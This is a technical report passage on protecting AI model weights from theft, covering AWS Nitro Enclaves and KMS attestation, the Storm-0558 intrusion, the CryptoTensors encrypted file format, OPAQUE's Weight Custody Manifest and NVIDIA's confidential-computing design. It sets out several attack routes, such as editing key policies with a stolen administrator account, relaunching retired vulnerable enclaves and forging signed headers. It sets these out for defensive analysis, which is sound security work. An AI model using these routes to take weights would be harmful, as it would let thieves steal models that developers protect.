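The tutorial runs the model on an ordinary processor. An enclave consists of processor cores and memory, and its only connection to the outside is vsock, so it can't directly access a graphics processor (GPU) attached to the parent. To use that GPU, code in the enclave would have to send the decrypted weights to the parent. AWS doesn't offer enclaves on some GPU instances, including the p6-b200 family.

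Memory speed limits the size of the model that an enclave can usefully run. A language model without special shortcuts reads all its weights once for each token (a short piece of text) that it writes. A 4-billion-parameter model takes up 8 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a processor that reads memory at 300 GB a second could produce at most 37 tokens a second. For a 140 GB model, the limit is about two tokens a second, which all users share if the processor handles their requests one at a time. Nitro Enclaves therefore suit small models, or a small program that handles keys for a larger system.

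In September 2025 AWS made attestation available for whole instances, including those with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). The customer builds a machine image and records its measurement. A security module called NitroTPM supplies a signed document about the running instance. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes KMS policies that check this document before allowing a key to be used. KMS encrypts its reply to a public key in the document, as in the reference design.

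When a whole instance serves as the enclave, there is no parent instance to exclude, and the instance's operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that treating an entire virtual machine as the enclave exposes more software to attack. The customer has to harden the instance. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing every way to log in, making storage read-only, running a firewall inside the instance and including only trusted software. If an administrator leaves remote login enabled, the image will still attest correctly, but the administrator will be able to log in and copy the weights.

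Instance attestation identifies the software but doesn't by itself encrypt data travelling between the processor and GPU. That encryption requires support in the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that approaches without such encryption are not airtight. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to an accelerator, so on these machines the weights' safety again depends on trusting AWS's statement about its own staff.

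### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on this arrangement that doesn't require breaking any encryption. A thief steals an administrator's login to the model owner's AWS account, finds the encrypted weights in an S3 bucket, and sees which KMS key protects them. The key policy doesn't let the administrator decrypt, so the thief edits it to add a permission with no attestation condition. KMS then unwraps the data key on request, and the thief downloads the weights and decrypts them elsewhere. The enclave is never involved, and KMS enforces its policy correctly throughout.

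Under the default key policy, key administrators can manage a key but cannot decrypt with it. AWS warns in its documentation that they can give themselves or anyone else permission to decrypt, because they can change the policy and create grants. A grant does not change the policy's text, so an auditor who reads only the policy will miss it.

A developer might respond by removing everyone's right to edit the policy. The key then becomes unmanageable, and only AWS Support can restore control of it. cloudonaut describes how an attacker with broad rights in the account, but none over the key, could delete the users and roles listed as key administrators, change the account's contact details, and ask AWS Support to reset the policy. The trusted computing base therefore also includes the AWS employees who handle these requests and whatever checks they make on the person asking.

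Moving the key into a separate account with its own administrators is a better defence. A thief must then compromise the key's account, and also the file's account unless they already have a copy of the file. Containment Chamber is a small project that protects a master key with Nitro Enclaves. Its documentation, *AWS Setup for Enclave*, recommends using several KMS keys in several accounts, each run by different people. It combines them with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveal nothing. With three pieces and a threshold of two, one corrupt administrator can neither obtain the secret nor block its use. However, each team has to review and approve every new enclave measurement.

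The owner can notice an attack from CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, where KMS records the measurement for requests from enclaves. A decryption logged without a measurement should raise an alarm immediately, but by then the thief already has the 32-byte data key. An alarm on policy edits and new grants comes earlier, but perhaps only by seconds. The owner's best chance to intervene is while the thief is downloading the weights, and the owner loses that chance if the thief copied the encrypted file months ago. Restricting downloads from S3 is therefore worthwhile even though the design doesn't rely on storage for secrecy. The log should go to an account that the key's administrators cannot change.

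Keeping the key service offline between uses works less well in a cloud. A KMS customer can disable a key, but an administrator can enable it again from anywhere, so a thief with a stolen administrator account can too. Disabling the key still stops a thief who has stolen only the right to decrypt. A disconnected machine in the owner's office gives more protection because somebody has to go and connect it.

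### Retired enclaves that can still get the key

A thief doesn't need to edit the policy if it still accepts an enclave with a known flaw. Suppose version 1 of an enclave program has a bug in the code that reads model files, and version 2 fixes it. During the changeover, the policy has to list both measurements because some servers still run version 1. Containment Chamber's *Enclave Operations* tells administrators to remove the old measurement once every instance has been updated. Skipping this step causes no errors, so it is easy to miss.

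An attacker who controls a parent instance can then launch the old image, which usually isn't secret. In this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, KMS releases the data key to the old enclave, and the attacker uses the bug to read the weights. Adding the parent's identity to the condition prevents the attack from other machines, but it doesn't help when the approved parent is the compromised one. Someone also has to edit the policy each time a server is replaced.

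Some developers write a policy that checks who signed an image instead of listing every image by hash. The policy then stays the same between releases, but KMS also accepts every old image with the same signature. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes the same problem for whole instances, where keeping out old images requires a new certificate, a new policy and updated machine images. Containment Chamber's signing certificate is expected to be replaced only once in several years, and the system also checks exact image measurements.

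Exact measurements are the better choice for protecting weights, although each new version of the enclave program requires a policy edit, and a malicious edit is easier to hide among many routine ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a well-designed enclave program can load many different models and may rarely need changing, so there should be few edits to review. Removing a measurement from the policy only stops KMS from releasing the key to those enclaves in the future. Enclaves that already hold the key keep it until they stop, so the owner also has to shut them down.

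### What AWS says about its own operators

AWS's hypervisor and key service stay in the trusted computing base however carefully the customer writes the policy. AWS says that nobody, including its most privileged operators, can log in to the physical servers that run instances or read an instance's memory. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, which AWS authenticates and logs, and none of which gives access to customer data. AWS accepts that this makes rare faults harder to diagnose, because engineers cannot examine the affected server and have to reproduce the fault with the customer on separate test hardware.

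AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group to check these claims. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the work as a review of the Nitro System's design, focused on specific claims about the security of its administrative commands. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists seven claims that the review supported, including that employees have no way to log in, that no command reaches customer content, and that every administrative action is logged. NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design".

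A sound design doesn't guarantee that every running server follows it. The seven claims also leave a route for an insider. Employees cannot put code directly onto a server, but people write, approve and sign the software that an authorised deployment service delivers to it. An attacker who got a malicious hypervisor release through this process would not need to log in to any server. The claims don't cover KMS either. AWS says that KMS also runs without operator access, but the later NCC Group review that it cites in the same post covered a different product, Amazon's service for managing containers.

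AWS has since reduced the amount of hypervisor code that customers must trust. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that handles all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. The component is close to Anderson's reference monitor, and it is small enough for AWS to prove mathematically that its code keeps virtual machines' data private and unaltered. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. AWS offers the component on instances with its Graviton5 processors and plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

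Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more cautious, saying that the provider effectively has both physical and network access to a cloud key service. AWS's technical restrictions make theft by a lone employee much harder. They give less protection if AWS's own software development is compromised, and an outside customer has few ways to check.

### When a provider's identity system fails

In May and June 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email held in Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. They included the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The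 intrusion shows how access control can fail for every customer of a cloud at once, though it involved email rather than model weights.

Microsoft's systems recognised users by tokens, which are digital passes signed with a Microsoft key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to sign tokens in other people's names. The key should not have worked for business or government email, but Microsoft had published the signing keys for both kinds of account in one shared list without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. Its mail service therefore accepted tokens signed with consumer keys for government mailboxes. With the stolen key, Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox in the service.

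Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so after an outage that year, and had no alert for overdue keys. Forgetting to remove an old measurement from a release policy is the same kind of mistake. Microsoft didn't detect the theft. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on June 15, and the next day it received further alerts from a rule it had built on a log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the group had obtained the key when the Board reported in March 2024.

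If a thief could forge identities in this way at a provider that also ran a model's key service, the attestation condition would still offer some protection. A forged token for the parent's role would not be enough, because KMS would also require an approved measurement. But a forged token for a policy editor would let the thief remove that requirement. Requiring a second editor's approval wouldn't help, since the thief could forge that identity too. Splitting the model's key among several accounts at the same provider wouldn't help either if one stolen signing key could open them all. The case shows that a provider's identity system can be a single point of failure, but it does not show that AWS has the same weakness, since the Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

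### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service, and the right one depends on whom the model's owner most needs to keep out.

| Place | Who could misuse it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | The provider; anyone who controls a policy editor's account | Little engineering, but a large trusted computing base |
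| A machine the owner controls | The owner's administrators; anyone who breaks into the machine | Building the service, checking attestations correctly, securing and maintaining an outside connection |
| Inside the enclave | Anyone who can exploit the enclave's code or hardware | Keeping keys through restarts; changing the rules safely |

The provider's key service is the easiest to use because it can already verify the provider's attestation documents. A customer that uses a different key service with Nitro Enclaves has to build the attestation check itself, and a mistake in that check could be as damaging as a bad policy. For example, a service that didn't check the document's signature would release the key to anyone who submitted the right measurement.

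Putting the service on the owner's machine stops a thief who has only stolen a cloud account from editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it eliminates the risk of a thief editing the policy, but the owner's machine also has administrators and some list of approved measurements, and a person who can change the list can steal the model. A failure of the cloud provider's identity system no longer exposes the key, as long as the owner's machine doesn't use that system for logins.

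A key service can generate the key inside an enclave and never expose it outside. On AWS, an enclave loses everything in memory when its parent instance stops, so the owner would have to keep several copies of the service running on different parents and let them pass the key to replacements. Enclaves cannot contact each other directly, so the parents would relay the key in encrypted messages. The service also needs a rule for deciding which enclaves may join. If the owner builds the rule into the measured code, no administrator can edit it, but removing a flawed version then requires replacing the whole service. If the rule can change, somebody must be authorised to change it, and that person again becomes a target for attackers.

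Most developers can reasonably start with the provider's service, keeping the key in a separate account and adding a rule that denies requests without attestation. For a model that a foreign intelligence service might want, the owner can require two services by encrypting the data key first under a KMS key and then under a key on its own machine. The enclave must pass both services' checks before it can read the weights, so a thief who controls only the provider's policy can't decrypt them. However, an outage at either service now prevents the model from loading. If each service is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, downtime roughly doubles, from about nine hours a year to about eighteen. Servers that have already loaded the model keep running through an outage.

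## Protection carried in the model file: CryptoTensors and the Weight Custody Manifest

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it. Meta approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Within days somebody posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent, a network whose users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent copyright takedown requests, but files shared over BitTorrent have no central copy to delete.

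Meta's access control decided who could download the weights from Meta but had no effect on what happened to a copy afterwards. The trusted computing base for secrecy therefore included every approved researcher and every computer on which one of them stored the file. Such a base fails easily because one leak is enough. If a hypothetical developer approves 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

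In June 2023 the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had vetted researchers, what technical safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an online service or in a sandbox that Meta ran. Both options keep the weights with the developer. Some customers insist on running the model on their own servers, which means the developer has to give them a file, but it can encrypt that file and control who gets the key.

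### One key for each tensor

Many developers publish models as Safetensors files. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, introduced the format because older model files could run arbitrary code on the computer that opened them. A Safetensors file stores weights in blocks called tensors, such as one matrix in one layer. The file starts with a header, a short text index that gives the name, dimensions, number type and position of every tensor, and the tensors follow as raw numbers. A program can read the index and then load only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would hide the index and make this impossible.

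*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor with its own random data key. It then encrypts the data keys with a wrapping key and stores them in the header. The header also holds the values needed to decrypt and check each tensor, where to fetch keys, access policies, and the developer's digital signature over all of this. An encrypted tensor is exactly as many bytes as the original, so it stays at the position listed in the index. Software that knows only the Safetensors format can still open the file, but the numbers it loads are meaningless.

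A program called a loader opens the file in five steps:

1. The loader reads the header and fetches the developer's public key from the place that the header names.
2. It checks the signature on the header.
3. It evaluates the local policy, which might restrict the model to certain devices.
4. It obtains the wrapping key. If a remote key service holds that key, the loader sends the header and measurements of the machine, and the service checks the header, evaluates the remote policy and returns the key.
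5. It decrypts each tensor when the program first asks for it, and keeps the decrypted copy in memory for later requests.

In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the wrapping key never leaves the key service. Here the loader receives the wrapping key, which gives access to every tensor in the model and in any other model the developer protected with the same key. Giving each tensor its own data key therefore doesn't limit what a thief can take from one compromised machine. Using a different wrapping key for each customer would at least limit the damage from a leaked wrapping key to that customer's copy of the file. The encrypted tensors could stay the same for everyone, with only the wrapped keys in the header differing, but then a customer who extracted the data keys could decrypt everyone's copy.

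The readable header also reveals the model's architecture, because the tensor names and dimensions show the number and width of its layers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic encrypt that information. Exposing it hardly matters for a company that has fine-tuned a public model on its own data, since the architecture is already public.

### The size limit on one encrypted message

Encrypting each tensor separately also avoids AES-GCM's limit on message size. The cipher splits a message into 16-byte blocks and uses a 32-bit counter to encrypt each block differently. After 2³² blocks the counter would start repeating, and two blocks encrypted with the same key and counter value reveal how their contents differ. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the US government's standard for the method, therefore caps one message at just under 2³² × 16 bytes, which is 64 GiB or 68.7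 GB.

Two messages of that size hold 137.4 GB, so a 140 GB model needs at least three. This limit applies to each message, whereas the 64 GB limit that Chrapek and colleagues calculated applies to everything encrypted under one key when software picks a new random number for every block. The two figures are equal only because both come from 2³² blocks of 16 bytes.

Encrypting each tensor separately is much more convenient than cutting the file into three pieces at arbitrary points. AES-GCM checks a message as a whole, so with three pieces a loader would have to process up to 64 GiB before it could rely on any of the data. The largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested has 707 tensors, averaging about 93 MB each. Even a very large tensor, such as a table of 150,000 word fragments with 8,192 two-byte numbers for each, takes up only about 2.5 GB.

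Using a separate key for each tensor is more a precaution than a necessity. AES-GCM must never use the same starting value twice under one key, and this can't happen across tensors if each key encrypts only one. A single data key would also have been safe if the software chose its starting values properly, since NIST (2025), the US standards agency, allows 2³² messages per key with random values, far more than the 707 tensors require.

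The limit on message size may eventually go away. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of the method with a 64-bit block counter, which would allow messages far larger than any model. In June 2026 NIST was still collecting comments and had no draft text.

### What the encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested their library on six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The server had 512 GB of memory and stored the files on a 7,200-rpm hard disk. They compared their library with the original Safetensors library, using both unencrypted and encrypted files, and averaged 20 runs of each benchmark. They also loaded the models in Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models. On unencrypted files, the new library was about as fast as the original. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter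 model.

| Measurement | Safetensors | CryptoTensors, encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the model from PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Loading in Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Loading in vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Text generation in vLLM | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

Encryption added only 178 KB to the file. It didn't slow down text generation, because by then the decrypted model is already in memory. Loading was much slower. Zhu and colleagues report an average loading slowdown of about eightfold in vLLM, but their measurements range from 6 to 20 times and average 13.

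Decryption accounts for very little of that time. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. The library spent the rest copying data within memory and converting it into a form that Python can use. At the measured speed, decrypting a 140 GB model would take about 25 seconds, so a better loader could remove most of the delay. The extra copies also tripled peak memory use in the PyTorch loading test.

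The operating system must have been serving the model files from memory, where it keeps recently read data, because the unencrypted 65 GB model loaded in under eight seconds. A hard disk of that type reads perhaps 250 MB a second, so loading from it should have taken more than four minutes. On a server that reads from a slow disk, the extra 104 seconds would lengthen loading by about 40%. The 15-fold slowdown in the table applies to servers with very fast storage or with the file already in memory.

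The format also lets a developer encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of the tensors in the 8-billion-parameter model made saving about 5% slower, compared with 56% for encrypting all of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts and still get strong confidentiality. They measured time and memory but did not test whether an attacker could do without the encrypted tensors. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the attacker can substitute the public model's tensors for the encrypted ones and may get something close to the fine-tuned model. Encrypting every tensor is the safer choice, especially since a better loader would keep the overhead low.

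### How small is the trusted computing base?

Zhu and colleagues say that they minimise the trusted computing base to "a small set of cryptographic primitives" (basic building blocks such as AES) and avoid depending on the rest of the system. Their attacker has the complete file but none of the keys. They assume that the key service is trustworthy, and the paper does not cover how to protect that service or distribute keys.

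The format protects against a thief who copies the file from a storage bucket or a public download site, because the thief would have to break AES. Even then, the trusted computing base includes the ciphers, the key service, the people who edit its policies, and every machine that has ever received the wrapping key.

The trusted computing base grows much further once the model runs. The loader decrypts the tensors inside an ordinary Python process and leaves them in memory, where the operating system, an administrator, or any program with permission to debug other programs can read them. Keeping the tensors secret therefore requires trusting the operating system and administrators, along with Python, the graphics driver and the software that runs the model.

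An authorised user who has loaded the model can save an unencrypted copy with one line of code, because the library's save function writes a standard Safetensors file unless the caller supplies encryption settings. The local policy can't prevent this, since the user runs the loader and can delete the check.

If Meta had released LLaMA in this format, someone with only the encrypted file could not have used it. An approved researcher could still have posted an unencrypted copy, or the encrypted file with its 32-byte wrapping key.

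A developer could try to avoid decryption on the user's machine by releasing the weights in a disguised form that still works. TaylorMLP (2024) replaces some of the weight matrices with the coefficients of a mathematical approximation, which also makes the model run up to eight times slower to discourage abuse. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) presents an attack that recovers the original weights from these coefficients. The paper also points out that schemes of this kind rest on informal arguments, with no proof that breaking them is as hard as solving a well-studied problem. The security of encryption is better established, but it protects the weights only until somebody decrypts them.

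Zhu and colleagues let a policy require an attestation report, so a developer could exclude the host by requiring the loader to run inside an enclave. The paper leaves integration with a key service to future work.

### Policies that travel with the file

Zhu and colleagues put the policy in the file so that a loader or key service needs no outside record of the rules, but the key service can't safely rely on the file alone.

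The loader uses the header to find the public key that checks the header's own signature. A thief could therefore rewrite the remote policy to admit any machine, point the header to their own public key, and sign the new header with the matching private key, and the signature would pass. A key service that found the public key in the same way would send the thief the wrapping key. To prevent this, the service needs its own record of which developer's signature goes with which wrapping key. The paper requires the service to verify the header but leaves the service itself out of scope, so whoever builds one has to add this protection.

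After a developer corrects a policy, a customer can still present the header of an older copy, which has a genuine signature, and ask for the key under the old rules. The service can prevent this form of rollback only by keeping a list of withdrawn headers or retiring the old wrapping key. To retire the key, the developer can wrap the same data keys under a new wrapping key and send customers a new header of a few hundred kilobytes instead of 65 GB of weights. However, customers who kept the old wrapping key can still use it to open the old header.

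The signature also doesn't fully protect the weights from modification. It covers the header, which contains a check value, or tag, for each encrypted tensor. AES-GCM tags catch changes by people who don't have the key. Someone who has it can alter a tensor and then adjust one 16-byte block so that the old tag still matches, which scrambles eight two-byte weights. An authorised customer could therefore pass a modified model to another customer under the developer's genuine signature. Unencrypted tensors have no tag in the format, so anyone could change those. Adding a 32-byte hash of every tensor to the signed header would close both gaps and add about 23 KB for the 707-tensor model.

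### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest. The standard sets out how a developer's key service should decide whether a customer's machine may have the key, which CryptoTensors does not cover. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE published a preview of the specification, a Python software kit and a public set of 91 tests. The standard is mainly for AI developers whose customers want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that a government requires to stay within its borders. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said the standard "protects the model from the customer".

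Key release works much as it does in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. The signed evidence must also contain a single-use challenge from the key service, and the developer can require attestation from the accelerator as well as the processor. The service also checks whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked, for instance after the manufacturer learned that attackers had broken a chip.

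The developer can also withdraw a customer's access later. If the model is not running, the service refuses the next request for the key. Withdrawing access from a running model is harder, because the enclave already has the key and the customer can block any message telling it to stop. The enclave software would have to renew its permission at regular intervals, as with the expiring credentials that Lampson and colleagues described, and it would need a clock that the customer couldn't slow down.

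OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, an AI accelerator, and separately on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which is good evidence against tampering on one build machine. The hardware runs matter because the 91 public tests don't run on real hardware. The tests feed the protocol artificial evidence signed under made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. OPAQUE's quick-start demonstration runs the key service and the customer's workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

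Passing all 91 tests shows that a developer's software handles the test cases correctly, including those it should refuse. But if the developer forgot to remove the made-up certificates before going live, the software would still pass every test, and it would release the model's key to anyone able to sign evidence under those certificates. The tests also don't check whether the approved enclave software leaks weights, or whether one of the developer's employees has added a bad program to the approved list. Help Net Security advises running a separate hardware test on the machine the developer plans to use.

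Even with real hardware and correct software, the service would accept a signature made with a key stolen from a chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and cites published research on physical attacks.

OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the standard. It sells a platform on which businesses run AI models and agents (SiliconANGLE, *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII*, 2026), and its market grows if developers demand attested hardware before they hand over a model. OPAQUE also produced the hardware results itself, so a developer with a valuable model should repeat them, using the open specification and software kit.

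### Comparing the two

The table compares CryptoTensors running in an ordinary process, as Zhu and colleagues tested it, with the Weight Custody Manifest running on real enclave hardware.

| | CryptoTensors, ordinary process | Weight Custody Manifest, enclave hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a thief who copies the stored file? | Yes | Yes |
| Stops an authorised user who wants to keep the weights? | No | Yes, if the approved software can't export them |
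| Stops a hostile host operating system? | No | Yes, unless the hardware or the enclave software has a flaw |
| Stops someone who controls the key service? | No | No |
| Stops someone with a stolen attestation key? | Only if the policy doesn't rely on attestation | No |
| Components trusted for secrecy | Ciphers, key service, authorised users, their operating systems and administrators | Ciphers, key service, chip makers, enclave software and the people who approve it |

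A developer that trusts its customers and worries mainly about stolen files and leaked downloads can use CryptoTensors on ordinary servers. The Weight Custody Manifest is for developers that don't trust the customer. It requires more expensive hardware, and somebody at the developer has to read every program a customer wants to run next to the weights. For example, if a customer asks to fine-tune the model with its own code, the developer has to make sure the code can't write the weights out along with the results.

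A developer could use both by storing the model as a CryptoTensors file and releasing its wrapping key only if the Weight Custody Manifest's checks pass. The loader would then run inside the enclave, so the developer would have to measure and review it like the rest of the enclave's software. The developer would also have to remove the save function that writes unencrypted files, or block the enclave from sending out anything as large as a model.

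## A proprietary model on a customer's own GPU servers: NVIDIA's reference architecture

Many businesses want to run the best models on their own servers, because their data must stay on site or because paying per request gets expensive. Developers are reluctant to allow this, since the customer's administrators could copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, is a reference architecture for this situation, a worked example for other companies to adapt. According to its *Introduction*, an online service protects the developer's model, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both.

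The developer builds a complete virtual machine image, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The customer's administrators prepare the server and start the image. Key release then works much as it does in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The difference is that in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier checks evidence about the GPU as well as the processor and the virtual machine's software, all tied to one nonce. NVIDIA's design covers running a model but not training or fine-tuning it.

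### Seven parties

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties. The table shortens NVIDIA's entries.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer ("model provider") | Weights, contents of the image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software; protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
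| Customer as data owner | Data rules, approved users, retention | Deciding what data goes in and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | Servers, host firmware, launch of virtual machines, network, storage | Availability, correct launch, approved operation | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Image start-up code, attestation client, measurement tools | Correct implementation, patches, enforcement of key release | Production model keys, unless it runs the key service |
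| Application developer | Gateway, application logic, handling of prompts | Application behaviour under the customer's data policy | Model keys, unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference measurements, release policy, key service | Enforcing the policy correctly; audit | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts, files and other inputs | Supplying authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

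The last column shows each party's intended access, but that doesn't determine who is in the trusted computing base. The software provider isn't supposed to hold the model's keys, but it writes code that runs in the virtual machine that receives them, and a back door in that code would expose the weights. The key-release authority could approve a program that copies the weights. Secrecy doesn't depend on the platform operator launching the right image, because a different image has a different measurement and gets no key.

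The separation also fails if one organisation holds the wrong combination of roles. The customer is often the data owner, platform operator and application developer, and combining these roles doesn't put the weights at risk. But if the customer were also the key-release authority, it could approve its own program and take the model. In NVIDIA's design, the keys and policy can sit in a key service on the customer's premises, so the model developer needs exclusive control of that policy.

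NVIDIA's companion design for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of servers, is less clear on this point. The design's *Trust & Threat Model* puts the key-release authority in charge of the reference values that attestation checks against, but its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the software provider and the platform operator register those values. An operator who could register values without the developer's approval could register a program that writes out the weights, so the developer should approve every entry itself.

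The customer also has to trust the developer, who chooses the software inside the environment where the model runs. NVIDIA says that all seven parties are outside that environment, but it lists a malicious image from the developer among the threats the design doesn't stop. The customer's main defence is to have its own network block every connection except those to approved addresses. Some approved connections, such as those to the key service, are encrypted, and a malicious image could hide prompts in one of them if the developer controlled the other end.

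The network gives the developer no comparable protection for the weights. Anthropic's idea of limiting how fast servers can send data out works only if the potential thief doesn't control the network equipment. Here the customer controls it, so the software inside the virtual machine has to keep the weights from leaving.

### Why the operator is still trusted for availability

As with any enclave, the operator can still shut the model down, because encryption hides data but can't keep a machine running. NVIDIA's design also requires operators to stay responsible for keeping the service up.

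The developer risks little by trusting the operator this far. The customer usually runs the platform, so stopping the model mostly harms the customer. Switching off the server also doesn't reveal the weights. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the keys protecting the virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPU are temporary, and that the hardware destroys them on shutdown or reset. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs how NVIDIA's protection works, found that the GPU also wipes its memory before the host can see it again. Without this wipe, an administrator could reset the GPU, assign it to another virtual machine and read what was left.

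The customer depends on the developer and NVIDIA for availability. A restarted server needs a fresh attestation and a key before it can load the model. It also needs NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's firmware, which a site without an internet connection has to store in advance. If the stored values are outdated, the site might accept firmware that NVIDIA has since withdrawn. If the customer updates the firmware, the model may not restart until the key-release authority approves the new measurement.

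### How the protection reaches the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the CPU's memory, but the model runs mostly on GPUs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP normally stop other devices from reading the virtual machine's private memory, so the weights need a protected route to the GPU and protection once they arrive.

1. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and closes a firewall that blocks the host from its memory and most of its control registers.
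2. The GPU driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU's firmware. On an H100, the GPU that Gu and colleagues studied, the two sides derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory, and the GPU combines it with measurements of its firmware to make the key that signs the report. A chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA.
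4. The verifier checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA has published. It also checks the evidence from the processor and the virtual machine.
5. After the key service releases the model's key, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the host can read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside.

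The host sees only encrypted weights in the buffer. Each message uses a new counter value, so the GPU rejects old messages that the host resends. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that encryption limits transfers to each GPU to about 10 GB a second. At that rate, a 140 GB model takes at least 14 seconds to reach one GPU. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the connection directly and avoid the buffer, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reported that mainstream software did not yet support this.

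The verifier has to check that the processor and GPU reports belong together. Otherwise, a host could present a genuine report from a protected GPU while attaching the virtual machine to a GPU with protection switched off, whose memory administrators can read directly. The draft standard *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), written for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, therefore requires a cryptographic link between the processor, virtual machine and GPUs before anyone releases a secret.

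A model too big for one GPU is split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links, but the previous generation, Hopper, does not. Hopper servers give all eight GPUs to one virtual machine, which keeps other tenants off the links but leaves the traffic readable to anyone who can tap the hardware. The difference matters more in a customer's building than in a shared cloud, because there the model must be protected from the customer, who has physical access to the servers.

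Even on Blackwell, the operator keeps some control over the links between GPUs. Yin and Wang found that on servers with eight B300 GPUs, the host runs the software that groups GPUs and programs the switches between them, and the virtual machine can't attest that software or its routing tables. Encryption should stop the operator from reading misdirected traffic, but this protection depends on NVIDIA's firmware handling the link keys correctly.

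### What outsiders could check

Much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic. They scanned the 16 MB of address space through which the host reads an H100's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which suggests that the firewall works. However, 1,042 locations still returned data whose meaning NVIDIA hasn't explained.

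The team also examined six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. On one, command contents were encrypted but queue information was not, so a hostile host could follow the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or skip them. On another, the duration of a transfer revealed something about its size. None of these flaws exposed the weights directly. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

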